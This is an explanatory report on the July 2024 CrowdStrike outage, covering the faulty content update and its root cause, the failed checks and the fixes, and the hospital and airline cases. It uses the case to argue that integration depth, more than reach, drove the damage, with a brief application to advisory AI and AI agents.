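# The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage: how one faulty update did so much damage, and what it shows about AI

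## The outage and the claim drawn from it

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million computers running Microsoft Windows. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres in many countries lost systems they depended on, and many accounts call it the largest IT outage in history, but the crashed machines made up less than one percent of all Windows computers. From this, Microsoft and a number of commentators concluded that the damage came more from where the software ran and what it could do there than from how many machines ran it. If they are right, the lesson is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because very many people consult AI models that can only give advice, while a growing number of AI systems have permission to act.

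### Security software, the kernel and content updates

CrowdStrike sells endpoint security software. An endpoint is any computer on an organisation's network, such as a laptop, a server or an airline check-in terminal. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a program called the sensor that runs on each endpoint. The sensor monitors events such as a program starting or a file changing, compares them with patterns typical of attacks, and can block whatever matches.

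Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware, and every other program relies on it. A serious fault in an ordinary program closes only that program, which the user can reopen, but a serious fault in kernel code can stop the whole machine, and Windows then shows the "blue screen of death".

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security vendors accept this risk. Code in the kernel can see activity across the whole system and can load early enough during start-up to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. It is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights. But it is less resilient, because kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Microsoft added that vendors can keep a small sensor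 in the kernel and do everything else, including reading updates, outside it, where a crash is recoverable. So handling Falcon's updates in the kernel was at least partly a design choice. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, defended that choice under oath before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in September 2024. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), he called kernel access the most effective way to stop attackers from tampering with security tools, and named a criminal group, Scattered Spider, that regularly tries to do so.

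Attackers change their methods quickly, so the sensor often needs new detection rules. A content update supplies new rules without changing the sensor's program code, and CrowdStrike delivers these updates in numbered channel files. Meyers testified that the company released 10 to 12 updates every day and sent them to all customers in one session. The updates installed automatically, and customers could not postpone them.

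CrowdStrike released new versions of its program code much more cautiously than content updates. New versions ran first on the company's own computers and then on those of early adopters, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not do the same for content updates because it regarded them as configuration data, not code. Customers' own precautions probably did little to make up for this. Large organisations typically test updates before passing them on to their staff, but Scientific American's *Massive CrowdStrike Tech Outage Highlights Global Vulnerabilities* noted that they may skip this for routine products like security tools. As a result, the files that changed most often, which were read by kernel software, went through the fewest checks before reaching users.

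### Seventy-eight minutes

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released a content update for Windows machines. The update was meant to detect attackers' misuse of named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). The new rules made CrowdStrike's sensor read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed Windows. The crashes were not the result of a cyberattack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it.

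Those 78 minutes decided who was hit. The update could crash a Windows machine only if the machine had version 7.11 or later of the sensor, was online during the window and downloaded the file. A computer that stayed off until the morning escaped, and so did every Mac and Linux machine. The time of day mattered too: it was the middle of the working day in much of Asia and Australia, early morning in Europe and around midnight on the US east coast. (Microsoft's first account dates the release to 18 July, which fits the clock at its headquarters near Seattle, where it was still the evening before.)

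CrowdStrike withdrew the file a little over an hour after releasing it, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restore those that had crashed. At first, technicians had to restart each computer and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online again by the afternoon of 24 July, US Pacific time, and about 99% by 29 July, roughly ten days after the outage began. Because the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, 99% was close to full recovery.

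### How many machines, and whose

The figure of 8.5 million affected Windows machines comes from *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, a blog post Microsoft published the day after the outage. Microsoft called the figure a current estimate and did not explain how it was calculated. It also put the figure at less than one percent of all Windows machines, which implies a total of more than 850 million.

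A week later some outlets reported that the estimate of 8.5 million affected machines had been too low. Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024), a reposted news item, reported that Microsoft had admitted this. Microsoft had written only that the machines that sent in crash reports were a subset of those affected, because Windows samples such reports and collects them only from customers who agree to share them. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*, that subset recorded over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines on the day of the outage. This is consistent with 8.5 million machines overall, but it isn't enough to confirm or correct the estimate. The estimate is probably good enough here, because the argument depends only on the rough size. Even twice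 that number would be a small share of Windows machines.

Those machines belonged to CrowdStrike's customers. Press reports at the time put these at more than 24,000 organisations, including nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the list of the largest US companies by revenue. Meyers's testimony is consistent with that percentage, giving 298 of the 500 as of April 2024, along with 43 of the 50 US states. The 24,000 figure looks like an older count. SC Magazine reported 23,019 customers in the company's 2023 fiscal year, and CrowdStrike's annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2024), put the total at 29,000 by the end of January 2024. With 29,000 customers, the outage hit about 290 machines per customer on average, though the spread was surely very uneven.

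According to the same annual report, CrowdStrike had sold mainly to large organisations and had only more recently turned to small and medium-sized firms. Most home computers never had the sensor, so the outage didn't affect them. The customer base has grown a good deal since. SC Awards Europe now lists more than 74,000 organisations, though it may count them differently.

### The claim

Microsoft wrote in the same post as the estimate that the wide economic and social impact reflected "the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run many critical services". The trade press repeated the point, for instance in TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next*. A year later, *Why One Bad Content Update Took Down Critical Services Worldwide* (Adeyinka, 2025) presented automation engineer Sheriff Adepoju's view that the contrast between the small share of machines affected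 and the size of the consequences is the whole story.

Ann Johnson, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, emphasised the software's position inside the computer, whereas Microsoft's post was about the computer's position inside the organisation. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) quotes her comparing the update to bad fuel, which travels through a car's entire engine. She said CrowdStrike works at a layer where a mistake affects all of Windows. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, combines the two explanations. It also suggests we should expect more of both problems, because the market rewards suppliers of business computing for making themselves as integral as possible and for having the deepest possible access to their customers' networks.

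The claim is that integration depth, not reach, made one defect so damaging. Both terms need definitions that do not depend on this case.

*Reach* is the number of machines or people that use a piece of software or an AI model. A weather app on a hundred million phones has enormous reach, so if it shows the wrong temperature one morning, many people will dress too warmly or too lightly.

*Integration depth* is how directly software can affect operations. It depends on the software's permissions, the processes that rely on it, and whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. A payroll program can be deeply integrated because it is allowed to move money out of the company's account, staff rely on it to get paid, and in many firms nobody checks each transfer before it goes out. A spreadsheet that calculates the same wages for a clerk to check and enter on the bank's website is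 much less deeply integrated.

Falcon was deep on all three counts, though the second held only indirectly. An airline doesn't need Falcon to check in passengers, but it needs the computer at the desk, and Falcon had the permissions to bring that computer down. The airline's operations depended on Falcon only because of where the sensor ran, and many managers may not have known about this dependence.

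Two other features of the outage could explain the damage instead of depth. One is *simultaneous release*, sending an update to all users at nearly the same time. A staged release is more cautious: the update goes to a small group first, and to more users only if no problems appear. The other feature is *recoverability*, how quickly and cheaply affected systems work again once the defect is gone. Recovery can take much longer than removing the defect.

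*Advisory AI* is an AI model whose output takes effect only if a person reads it and acts on it. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to draft a complaint to the landlord, but the landlord receives nothing until the tenant has read the draft and sent it. An AI agent can take actions itself, such as sending the complaint. Advisory AI can have very great reach, but by definition it has little depth, at least as long as the person really checks the output.

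### What would count against it

Because depth has several parts, someone can point to one of them after any bad failure and call the system deep, which could easily make the claim impossible to refute. A fair test requires judging a system's depth from its permissions and position before looking at the harm its failure caused.

On that basis, a shallow system that caused comparable harm would be strong evidence against the claim, because it would show that reach alone can cause that much harm. One example would be a program with no special permissions whose wrong output very many people acted on within the same few hours.

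A system with deep access that failed harmlessly because its maker had staged the update would also count against the claim, since the method of release would then explain much of what the claim attributes to depth. Mark Green, the chairman of the House committee, took roughly this view at the hearing. When Meyers confirmed that CrowdStrike no longer sent content updates to everyone at once, Green said he thought that change alone would have prevented what happened. Falcon's record partly supports him. Meyers testified that the company had sent out content updates at the same daily pace since it began using them, and that the tool for checking them was more than a decade old. At ten a day for ten years, about 36,500 updates went to a sensor with deep access, and Meyers knew of no earlier case of this fault. Deep access evidently does no damage until a defect arrives, and the method of release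 determines how many machines the defect reaches before anyone notices.

Recoverability could weaken the claim in a similar way. Analysts at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that the fix took hold slowly, with some systems needing as many as 15 restarts, and that the delay added to the billions in losses. If every machine had recovered by itself at 05:27, the same defect at the same depth would presumably have caused only about an hour of disruption. Depth and recoverability are hard to separate in this case, though, because the kernel fault also kept the machines from starting normally.

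The last objection is that the "less than one percent" figure may use the wrong denominator, since it counts all Windows machines, including hundreds of millions that do nothing critical. Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, and Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, put the company's share of the endpoint security market at 17.7%. His colleague Bennie Thompson saw the outage as a case of vendor concentration, meaning that too many important organisations relied on one supplier. That is an argument about reach, measured in organisations rather than machines. If Thompson is right, the outage is weaker evidence for depth than the headline comparison suggests, and the low permissions of advisory AI are less reassuring wherever a large share of important organisations consult the same model.

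## Engineering reports: how one file crashed Windows

The defect behind the outage was a counting error. CrowdStrike had defined a new kind of detection rule with 21 inputs, but the code that ran those rules supplied only 20. The error was on customers' machines for almost five months before any rule used the missing input. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published on 6 August 2024, gives the fullest account. Readers can check parts of it against Microsoft's examination of crash reports and Meyers's testimony to Congress.

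### Twenty-one fields, twenty inputs

Falcon's detection rules depend on two things that reach customers by different routes. One is the rule type, which is program code inside the sensor. It fixes which facts about an event a rule may examine, much as a printed form fixes which boxes a clerk can fill in. The other is the rule itself, the completed form, which arrives in a channel file. A component of the sensor, the interpreter, then compares each rule with what is happening on the machine. (CrowdStrike's own names for these are Template Type, Template Instance and Content Interpreter.)

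CrowdStrike made version 7.11 of the sensor generally available on 28 February 2024. It added a rule type for detecting the misuse of named pipes, and channel file 291 carried the rules of that type. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for the type, but the code that collected the facts about each pipe and passed them to the interpreter supplied only 20.

At first the mismatch had no effect. A wildcard in a rule's field matches any value, so the interpreter doesn't need to read the value. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company released one rule of the new type on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four had a wildcard in the 21st field and worked.

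On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required field 21 to match a specific pattern. A sensor that had loaded the new file would crash its machine the next time Windows reported a named-pipe event. Windows programs use named pipes constantly, so most machines probably crashed soon afterwards.

CrowdStrike's full analysis indicates that the mistake was in the program code from February. The company's lasting repair was to make the sensor supply 21 inputs, so 21 was the intended number, and the July rule was valid by the company's definition. CrowdStrike's shorter documents make the July file look at fault. *Executive Summary* (CrowdStrike, 2024) describes a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21, and in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told Congress that the update contained an extra input.

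CrowdStrike had released version 7.11 in stages, as it did with all its program code. This did not reveal the mismatch in 7.11, because nothing in that version could trigger it without a suitable rule. CrowdStrike then sent the file that triggered it to everyone at once.

### Reading past the end of a list

Suppose a program keeps a list of 20 items in memory, starting at position 1000, and each item takes up 8 bytes. Programmers usually count from zero, so the first item has index 0 and the last has index 19. To find an item, the computer multiplies its index by 8 and adds 1000. Index 19 gives position 1152, where the last item begins. Index 20 would refer to a 21st item, at position 1160.

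The list ends before position 1160, but that position still exists and probably holds something unrelated. Unless the programmer has added a check that the index is within the list, the computer reads whatever is there and treats it as item 21. This common mistake is called an out-of-bounds read. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on proving software correct mathematically, notes that it was sixth in the 2024 ranking of software weaknesses by MITRE, a US research organisation.

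The 20 items in Falcon's list were pointers, meaning addresses of other places in memory, and each led to a record with the length and location of a piece of text. The July rule made the sensor fetch the item at index 20, so it read the 8 bytes just after the end of the list. That read succeeded. The code then checked whether the value was zero, which usually marks an empty pointer, but the stray value wasn't zero and passed the check. When the sensor used the value as an address and tried to read from there, the read failed because the address did not lead to valid memory.

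The interpreter ran inside csagent.sys, a driver (software that works as part of the kernel), so the failed read stopped the whole machine and not just Falcon. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle faulty content without crashing, but according to the Windows error notice, ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of fault.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) rejected some reports suggesting that attackers could use the same fault to take over a machine. The sensor used the value it fetched only as text to compare with a pattern, never as an instruction or a memory address to write to. Channel files contain no program code, and the interpreter can do little more than run a fixed series of text comparisons.

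CrowdStrike was therefore right to describe the update as data and not code. But the data included the index that determined which memory the kernel driver read, so the update could still crash Windows. The company's release process did not account for that.

### What the crash dump proves

When Windows crashes, it can save a crash dump, a copy of part of the machine's memory and of the processor's state. Microsoft analysed dumps from the outage and published one on 27 July. It shows that the driver csagent.sys had opened channel file 291 and was trying to read an invalid memory address. Any customer with a dump can repeat the analysis with free tools. Microsoft did not try to establish how the file led to the bad read, which would have taken further work on CrowdStrike's driver. Its engineers also could not trace the driver's instructions very far back, because the reports that customers'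 machines send in are compressed.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis fills that gap with its own crash dump, which shows 20 evenly spaced pointers followed by a 21st value that is not a valid pointer. The processor register holding the requested index contained 14 in hexadecimal, or 20 in decimal, which refers to the 21st item because counting starts at zero. CrowdStrike chose this dump as representative and added its own labels to the code, but Microsoft's dump provides outside confirmation. It shows a crash at the same instruction, with 20 in the same register.

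The two dumps also suggest that the stray value was the length of the first input together with some leftover bytes, which the driver used as an address. In CrowdStrike's dump, the record for the first input begins exactly where a 21st pointer would have been. The lower half of the stray value is 106 in that dump, a plausible length for a piece of text, and 116 in Microsoft's. Such a value is never zero and almost never a valid address, which would explain why so many different machines failed in the same way.

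Some crashed machines had a copy of channel file 291 that contained only zeros, which CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* explains as a result of the crash. Windows fills the space for a new file with zeros for security reasons and often writes the real contents a little later. The sensor had read the rules from memory, and the machine crashed before Windows had copied them to the disk. During the first days, some people who found the zeros concluded instead that CrowdStrike had sent out an empty file.

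Other evidence that the file caused the crashes doesn't depend on dumps at all. Machines that never received the file kept working, and deleting it brought crashed machines back. Outsiders had also got quite far before CrowdStrike explained anything. Gergely, in *The biggest-ever global outage*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, recounts how Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, identified the driver, the failing instruction and the channel file while the outage was still going on. (The newsletter's summary calls the fault an attempt to write to memory, but the instruction Wardle found was a read.)

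However, a crash dump cannot show that the earlier rules had wildcards, what CrowdStrike tested, or why its checks passed the file. CrowdStrike is the only source for these details. Much of its account is believable because it includes embarrassing admissions that the company had not run the new rules before release and had not released them in stages. Meyers repeated the main points under oath, and the company hired two outside firms to review its code.

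There are also reasons to be cautious about CrowdStrike's account. The company was facing lawsuits, and it said little about the people and decisions behind the error. In written questions printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Green asked why nobody had caught the mismatch, and the company repeated the general description it had already published. It also denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage, and rejected a claim by almost two dozen former employees, reported by the news site Semafor, that it put speed before quality. There is good documentation of how the error got through, but little on why CrowdStrike's engineers worked in a way that allowed it.

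### Why every check missed it

Meyers told the subcommittee that the failure was a "perfect storm" and compared it to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, remarked that perfect storms now seem to come every other year. His doubt was reasonable, because a perfect storm is a coincidence of unrelated events, and most of CrowdStrike's checks failed for one of two shared reasons. They either used wildcards in field 21 or relied on the definitions file, which gave the number of inputs as 21.

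The tests missed the fault because of the wildcards. During development, CrowdStrike ran a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, chosen to represent normal use. An engineer selected the test data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time. The tests were meant to check that the right data reached the rules and that the rules raised the right alerts, and they passed.

On 5 March the company ran a stress test on a range of operating systems. The test used a rule that matched any possible value, to bring out bad interactions with the rest of the system. Matching any value doesn't require reading a particular one, so the test could not find this fault.

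The validator, the program that checks every channel file before release, relied on the definitions file, which had the wrong field count. It compared the July rules with that file, found 21 fields in both and passed the rules. CrowdStrike's tool for writing rules was built around the same file, so the engineer who wrote the July rules had the same wrong count and no reason to check how many fields the sensor supplied. Comparing the number of fields in the definitions file with the number the sensor supplied would have exposed the mismatch when CrowdStrike built the sensor in February, but the build process did not include that check.

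Running the new rules would also have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike did not load them into a working interpreter before release. According to its preliminary review, the company released them based on the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the four earlier rules. But the stress test and the earlier rules had never used field 21, and the validator had the wrong number of fields, so this evidence gave little reason to trust a rule that used that field.

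Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike partly over the missing trial run, alleging that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* adds that Delta also complained of the lack of a staged release. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, ruled that these allegations were enough for a claim of gross negligence to go ahead, without finding that they were true. Delta is very likely right about the single-computer test, because an ordinary named-pipe event was enough to crash a Windows machine with version 7.11 and the July file.

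Two protections could have limited the damage after the validator passed the file. A bounds check in the interpreter would have stopped the bad read by comparing the index with the length of the list before each read, but CrowdStrike had not written one for these inputs. A staged release would have crashed a small group of machines first. When Green asked at the hearing whether AI or a person had decided to send out the update, Meyers said that AI had not made the decision and that the release was part of a standard process.

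### Certification and start-up

Microsoft certifies drivers through its Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme, and CrowdStrike put every new version of the sensor through it. To pass, a vendor has to examine the driver's code with automated tools, test the driver with random input and run it under close monitoring. Both the missing input and the missing bounds check were faults in the sensor's own code, so SecurityWeek understated the driver's role when it concluded from this certification that the real cause was the content passed to the driver.

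The certification covered the driver together with the channel files current at the time of testing, but CrowdStrike sent out new files every day without having the driver certified again. The gap was particularly wide for version 7.11. The first rule for named pipes went to customers on 5 March, a week after the release of 7.11, so Microsoft's tests almost certainly never involved a real rule of this type. Microsoft has its own staged process for drivers that vendors distribute through Windows Update, but the channel files came straight from CrowdStrike's servers.

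CrowdStrike's drivers start early to catch malicious programs that do the same. Microsoft has a special category for security drivers that need to load near the beginning of start-up, and one of the four CrowdStrike drivers on the machine Microsoft examined was in that category. Csagent.sys, the driver that crashed, also loads early in start-up.

On 19 July this early start could trap a crashed machine in a loop. It restarted, loaded csagent.sys, read the faulty file from its disk and crashed at the next named-pipe event. The corrected file was available from 05:27 UTC, but the sensor could fetch it only over the network, and a computer usually connects to the network fairly late in start-up. A restart fixed the machine only if the download finished before the crash.

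CrowdStrike's guidance hub advised customers to restart affected machines so they had a chance to download the corrected file before crashing again. It recommended a network cable because it connects considerably faster than Wi-Fi. On 23 July CrowdStrike added the faulty file to a list of known bad files on its servers, which could stop the repeated crashes on some machines without a technician, but only if they had a strong connection. If a machine still kept crashing, someone had to delete the file.

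### CrowdStrike's corrections

CrowdStrike wrote the first correction on the day of the outage and had planned or finished the others by 6 August, according to its root cause analysis.

| Weakness | Correction | Date in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the two numbers of inputs when CrowdStrike built the sensor | Automatic comparison for every rule type; no other type had a mismatch | Written 19 July, in use 27 July |
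| The interpreter had no bounds check for these inputs | Checks on the index and on the length of the list | Added 25 July; update for existing sensors due 9 August |
| The sensor supplied 20 inputs | The sensor supplies 21 | Update due 9 August |
| The validator relied on the definitions file | The validator rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies | Due 19 August; a temporary rule allowed only wildcards in field 21 |
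| Tests had wildcards in field 21 | Tests require a real match in each field | Done by 6 August |
| New rules went out without a trial run | Tests of every new rule before release | Done by 6 August |
| All customers received content updates at once | Staged release, with a pause at each stage to watch for problems | Done by 6 August |

In his written answers after the hearing, Meyers confirmed that the bounds check and the related repairs to the sensor were in place. At the hearing, he called the new release method the primary change. Content updates now go through the same stages as new program code. Customers can assign different machines to different stages, delay updates on the most sensitive ones, or refuse updates entirely. CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even for an urgent threat.

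However, Meyers pointed out that a machine waiting for an update lacks the latest information about attackers, and he said that threats can change from one minute to the next. How much protection customers lose will depend on how long the stages last, and he gave no figure for that. For a hospital or an airline, a delay of some hours seems minor compared with the risk of another 19 July, but an organisation under attack at that moment might disagree.

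These corrections make a defect less likely and slow its spread, but they leave the interpreter in the kernel. CrowdStrike wrote that it adopts alternatives as Windows adds support for them, and that much work remains before a security product can work without a kernel driver.

### Which conditions were necessary

Many conditions were necessary for the outage, meaning that it would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The July rule would have done no harm if the sensor had supplied 21 inputs or the interpreter had checked bounds. A validator that used the right number of inputs, or a single trial run, would also have prevented the outage if CrowdStrike had acted on the result. The pattern in field 21 affected only when the outage happened. CrowdStrike had created the field to use it, so one of its engineers would presumably have written such a rule eventually.

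The fault could stop whole machines only because the software had kernel access, and Meyers conceded the general point when Swalwell pressed him. He had also said, correctly, that software can fail outside the kernel. But if the interpreter had run as an ordinary program, the same bad read would have shut down only part of Falcon. Check-in desks would have stayed open, though millions of machines might have gone without some of their protection for a few hours, which is a real danger.

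The file could have crashed a single computer however it was released, but it caused a worldwide outage only because CrowdStrike released it to customers simultaneously. Meyers said that CrowdStrike would now detect such a fault internally, before any customer received the file. That is easy to believe for this fault, because it quickly crashed ordinary machines. Staged release protects less well against defects that take a long time to appear or need a rare combination of circumstances, and the mismatch in version 7.11 was one such defect until July.

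The driver loaded early in startup and needed the network to get the corrected file, which explains why the outage lasted so long, though not why it began. If the driver had loaded later, or if machines had automatically gone back to the last working file after a crash, many would probably have been running again within minutes.

The engineering evidence partly confirms the claim about integration depth. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, its error in reading a list crashed the whole computer, which wide distribution alone could not have done. But the evidence cannot show that kernel access mattered more than simultaneous release, because removing either would have prevented most of the harm. Comparing their effects requires outages in which only one of the two was present.

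## Case reports: a hospital system and two airlines

CrowdStrike sent all its customers the same faulty file, and its sensor had the same kernel access on every Windows machine, but the consequences differed greatly between customers. ECU Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, had most of its crashed computers working again within a day and never lost its patient record system. United Airlines needed about three days to return to normal. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 1,200 flights on both the first day and the fourth. Nearly all the public evidence about these cases comes from organisations describing their own conduct or suing each other, so it matters who supplied each figure.

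### ECU Health: 8,647 crashes, 729 repairs by hand

ECU Health runs nine hospitals and 185 clinics in eastern North Carolina. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of ECU Health's IT department, reports 8,647 blue-screen crashes on 19 July among about 14,500 devices. The paper treats this as roughly 60% of the devices, which assumes that each crashed about once. Some probably crashed several times, so the true share may be lower.

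The first reports of crashes reached ECU Health's IT department at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, so a restarted machine had a chance to fetch the corrected version. At 8:20 ECU Health emailed all staff, telling them to restart a crashed workstation twice before doing anything else. A restart fixed most workstations.

If a machine kept crashing, a technician had to go to it and start it in safe mode. In safe mode Windows loads only the drivers it needs to run, so CrowdStrike's driver could not crash the machine again. To remove the faulty channel file, the technician deleted every file whose name began with C-00000291, then restarted the computer normally. The sensor downloaded the corrected file soon afterwards.

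Disk encryption slowed the repairs. Many organisations use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles the contents of a disk so that someone who steals the computer cannot read them. The computer normally unlocks the disk by itself when it starts, but starting in safe mode can require a recovery key, a long number unique to that machine, which a technician has to look up and type in. An organisation that keeps its recovery keys on a crashed Windows server has to repair that server first.

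Safe mode did not work on some workstations, so the technicians started a different operating system, Kali Linux, from a USB stick and used it to delete CrowdStrike's files. If that failed too, they erased the machine and reinstalled its standard software. They did this to about 150 thin clients (simple terminals that rely on a central server) and about 100 workstations used for managing mobile devices.

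In total, 729 devices at ECU Health needed hands-on repair, about 8% of the number of crashes. Dennis and colleagues leave unclear whether the 729 includes the 250 or so reinstalled machines. If it doesn't, the share rises to about 11%. Either figure conflicts with the common account that technicians had to visit every crashed computer and delete the file by hand.

The two accounts can be reconciled. A restart is also work by hand, but a nurse can do it in a few minutes, whereas safe mode takes a technician with the right key. The type of machine also mattered. ECU Health had about 100 servers that supported its patient records, for instance by handling printing, and that kept their files from one session to the next. According to Dennis and colleagues, technicians repaired the affected servers of this kind in safe mode, not with a simple restart. An organisation with thousands of such servers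 could have needed hand repair for most of its important machines. ECU Health's 8% is therefore good evidence that many office computers recovered without a technician, but a poor guide to recovery at a company that mainly lost servers.

### Why the patient records stayed up

ECU Health's clinicians reach the electronic patient record through about 700 Windows servers, and the faulty update hit around a third of them. The record system kept running throughout, but staff could open it only from workstations that had not crashed.

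Dennis and colleagues attribute this largely to the time of day. CrowdStrike's faulty file was available from 12:09 to 1:27 a.m. North Carolina time. Few people use the records at that hour, so many of the servers were idle and did not meet the conditions for a crash. If CrowdStrike had released the file at noon local time, with every server busy, the hospitals could well have lost the records altogether.

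The servers were also easy to restore. Whenever one restarts, it discards any changes made since the last start and loads a clean image, a ready-made copy of Windows and its programs. Restarting therefore removed the faulty file. This worked only after 1:27, since a server restarted earlier could have downloaded the file again. ECU Health presumably chose this design because it makes hundreds of identical servers easier to manage, but it also helped with recovery from a bad update.

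Mobile phones helped because they don't run Windows. ECU Health had given phones to its clinical staff in the months before the outage, and staff could use them to keep giving medication when the nearest workstation was down. The phones still depended partly on Windows, since some of the workstations that managed them had crashed, and the morning email included instructions for staff to unplug the docking stations of phones that had problems.

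ECU Health's informaticists, who work between the clinical staff and the IT department, also helped with the recovery. They telephoned the manager or charge nurse of every unit, then went to the wards, where they helped staff with the repair steps and put sticky notes on crashed machines that someone had already reported. They also reassured colleagues who had seen social media posts calling the outage a cyberattack. The main hospital closed its command centre at 8:18 on Saturday morning, about 30 hours after the first crashes.

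The effect on patients is less clear. Dennis and colleagues write that operations continued with minimal disruption, but they also describe disrupted work, radiology images that staff could not open, and late laboratory results that added to delays in diagnosis and treatment. They do not count the delayed procedures or report whether any patient was harmed. "Minimal disruption" is an IT department's assessment of its own response, and it probably means that the hospitals stayed open and kept treating people.

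Their criticism of that response is more convincing because they had no reason to invent it. The first crash reports came in at 1:30, but nobody told the IT executive on call until 3:40, and the command centre opened only at 5:30. ECU Health had not organised its repairs during four of the quietest hours of the day, when technicians could have reached machines without interrupting anyone's work.

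### Delta: five days of cancellations

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The cancellations disrupted the plans of 1.3 million customers and cost the airline $500 million, according to Shepardson's *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Reuters earlier put the number of passengers at 1.4 million and reported that Delta calculated its cost as $550 million in lost revenue and added expenses, minus $50 million saved on fuel for the cancelled flights.

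On the first day, the crashes took down check-in desks, gates and back-office servers together, and Delta stopped its flights. That day accounted for only about a sixth of the 7,000 cancellations. The main cause of the later ones seems to have been the program Delta uses to keep track of its crews.

An airline needs enough pilots and flight attendants at the right airport to operate a flight, and the law limits how long they may work. Every cancelled flight leaves a crew in the wrong place for its next flight, so the airline has to replan that flight too. After the stop on Friday, Delta had to make an enormous number of these changes at once. Its chief information officer, Rahul Samant, said that the crew-tracking program was running again at about 11 o'clock that morning but had been working through a backlog of changes ever since. Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, also blamed the number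 of changes.

Delta's cancellations led to more cancellations. One or two crew members would reach a gate and wait for colleagues whom Delta was still trying to find. By the time the crew was complete, the first arrivals had often run out of legal working hours, so Delta cancelled the flight. That left the plane and its crew in the wrong city for the next morning. Delta reported normal operations again on 25 July. Southwest Airlines had gone through a similar collapse in December 2022.

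By Saturday, a working but overloaded program was causing Delta more trouble than crashed software. CrowdStrike's corrected file could restore computers, but it couldn't reduce that program's workload or get pilots to Atlanta.

### United: a loss counted for insurers

United's losses are public because of a dispute with one of its insurers. In a complaint filed in federal court in Chicago on 21 July 2026, the airline said the outage forced it to cancel more than 1,600 flights, about 12% of its schedule, and stranded more than 200,000 passengers. The 12% must cover several days, since it implies a schedule of about 13,000 flights. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) gives the total covered loss as $113,670,277.

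The defendant, Homesite Insurance, had asked the same court a day earlier to rule that it owed nothing. According to *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026), Homesite described several days of disruption in which United cancelled flights and could not take payments at airports. It also said that United was fully back online by the morning of Monday 22 July and cancelled only one flight that day, while Delta cancelled over 1,200.

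The dispute is more about which of United's losses are insured than about the outage itself. United spent $20,423,430 on meals, hotels, transport, cash payments and travel credits for stranded passengers. It argues that the law required these payments, which would make them insured "passenger compensation". Homesite replies that United called its travel certificates "gestures of goodwill" and issued them without the insurers' written consent. Homesite also objects to a claim for lost revenue on later flights that ran on schedule, and alleges that United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties and was trying to collect twice.

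Under the insurance policy, how hotel bills are classified could determine whether Homesite owes United anything. United bears the first $50 million of losses. Homesite pays half of a $10 million layer of coverage that begins after another $45 million in losses. If United's total includes its own $50 million, about $63.7 million remains above that amount, enough to use up the layer. Without the passenger payments, only about $43.2 million would remain, and Homesite would owe nothing.

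United has an interest in a high total, but it says in its complaint that seven other insurers examined the same loss and paid their full limits. If so, the figure is more trustworthy than an airline's usual estimate of its own losses, because those insurers would have saved money by finding fault with it. The number of cancellations is slightly higher than the roughly 1,500 in AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage*, but the difference is too small to matter here.

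Delta lost $500 million over 7,000 cancelled flights and United lost $114 million over 1,600, which is about $71,000 per cancelled flight for both. The close match is partly luck, since the two totals do not count the same things. It still suggests that Delta lost more mainly because it cancelled over four times as many flights, not because each one cost more.

### Why Delta took longer

American Airlines had largely recovered by Friday evening, but United took until Monday and Delta until the following Thursday. CrowdStrike had sent all three the same file, so the difference must be due mostly to the airlines themselves.

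Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports Bastian's explanation that Delta depended on Windows more than its competitors did. Delta said that about 60% of its most critical systems ran on Windows, including the backups, and that its staff had to reset around 40,000 servers by hand. That is about 55 times the number of devices ECU Health's technicians repaired. Backups that run the same software as the main systems are of little use when the fault is in that software.

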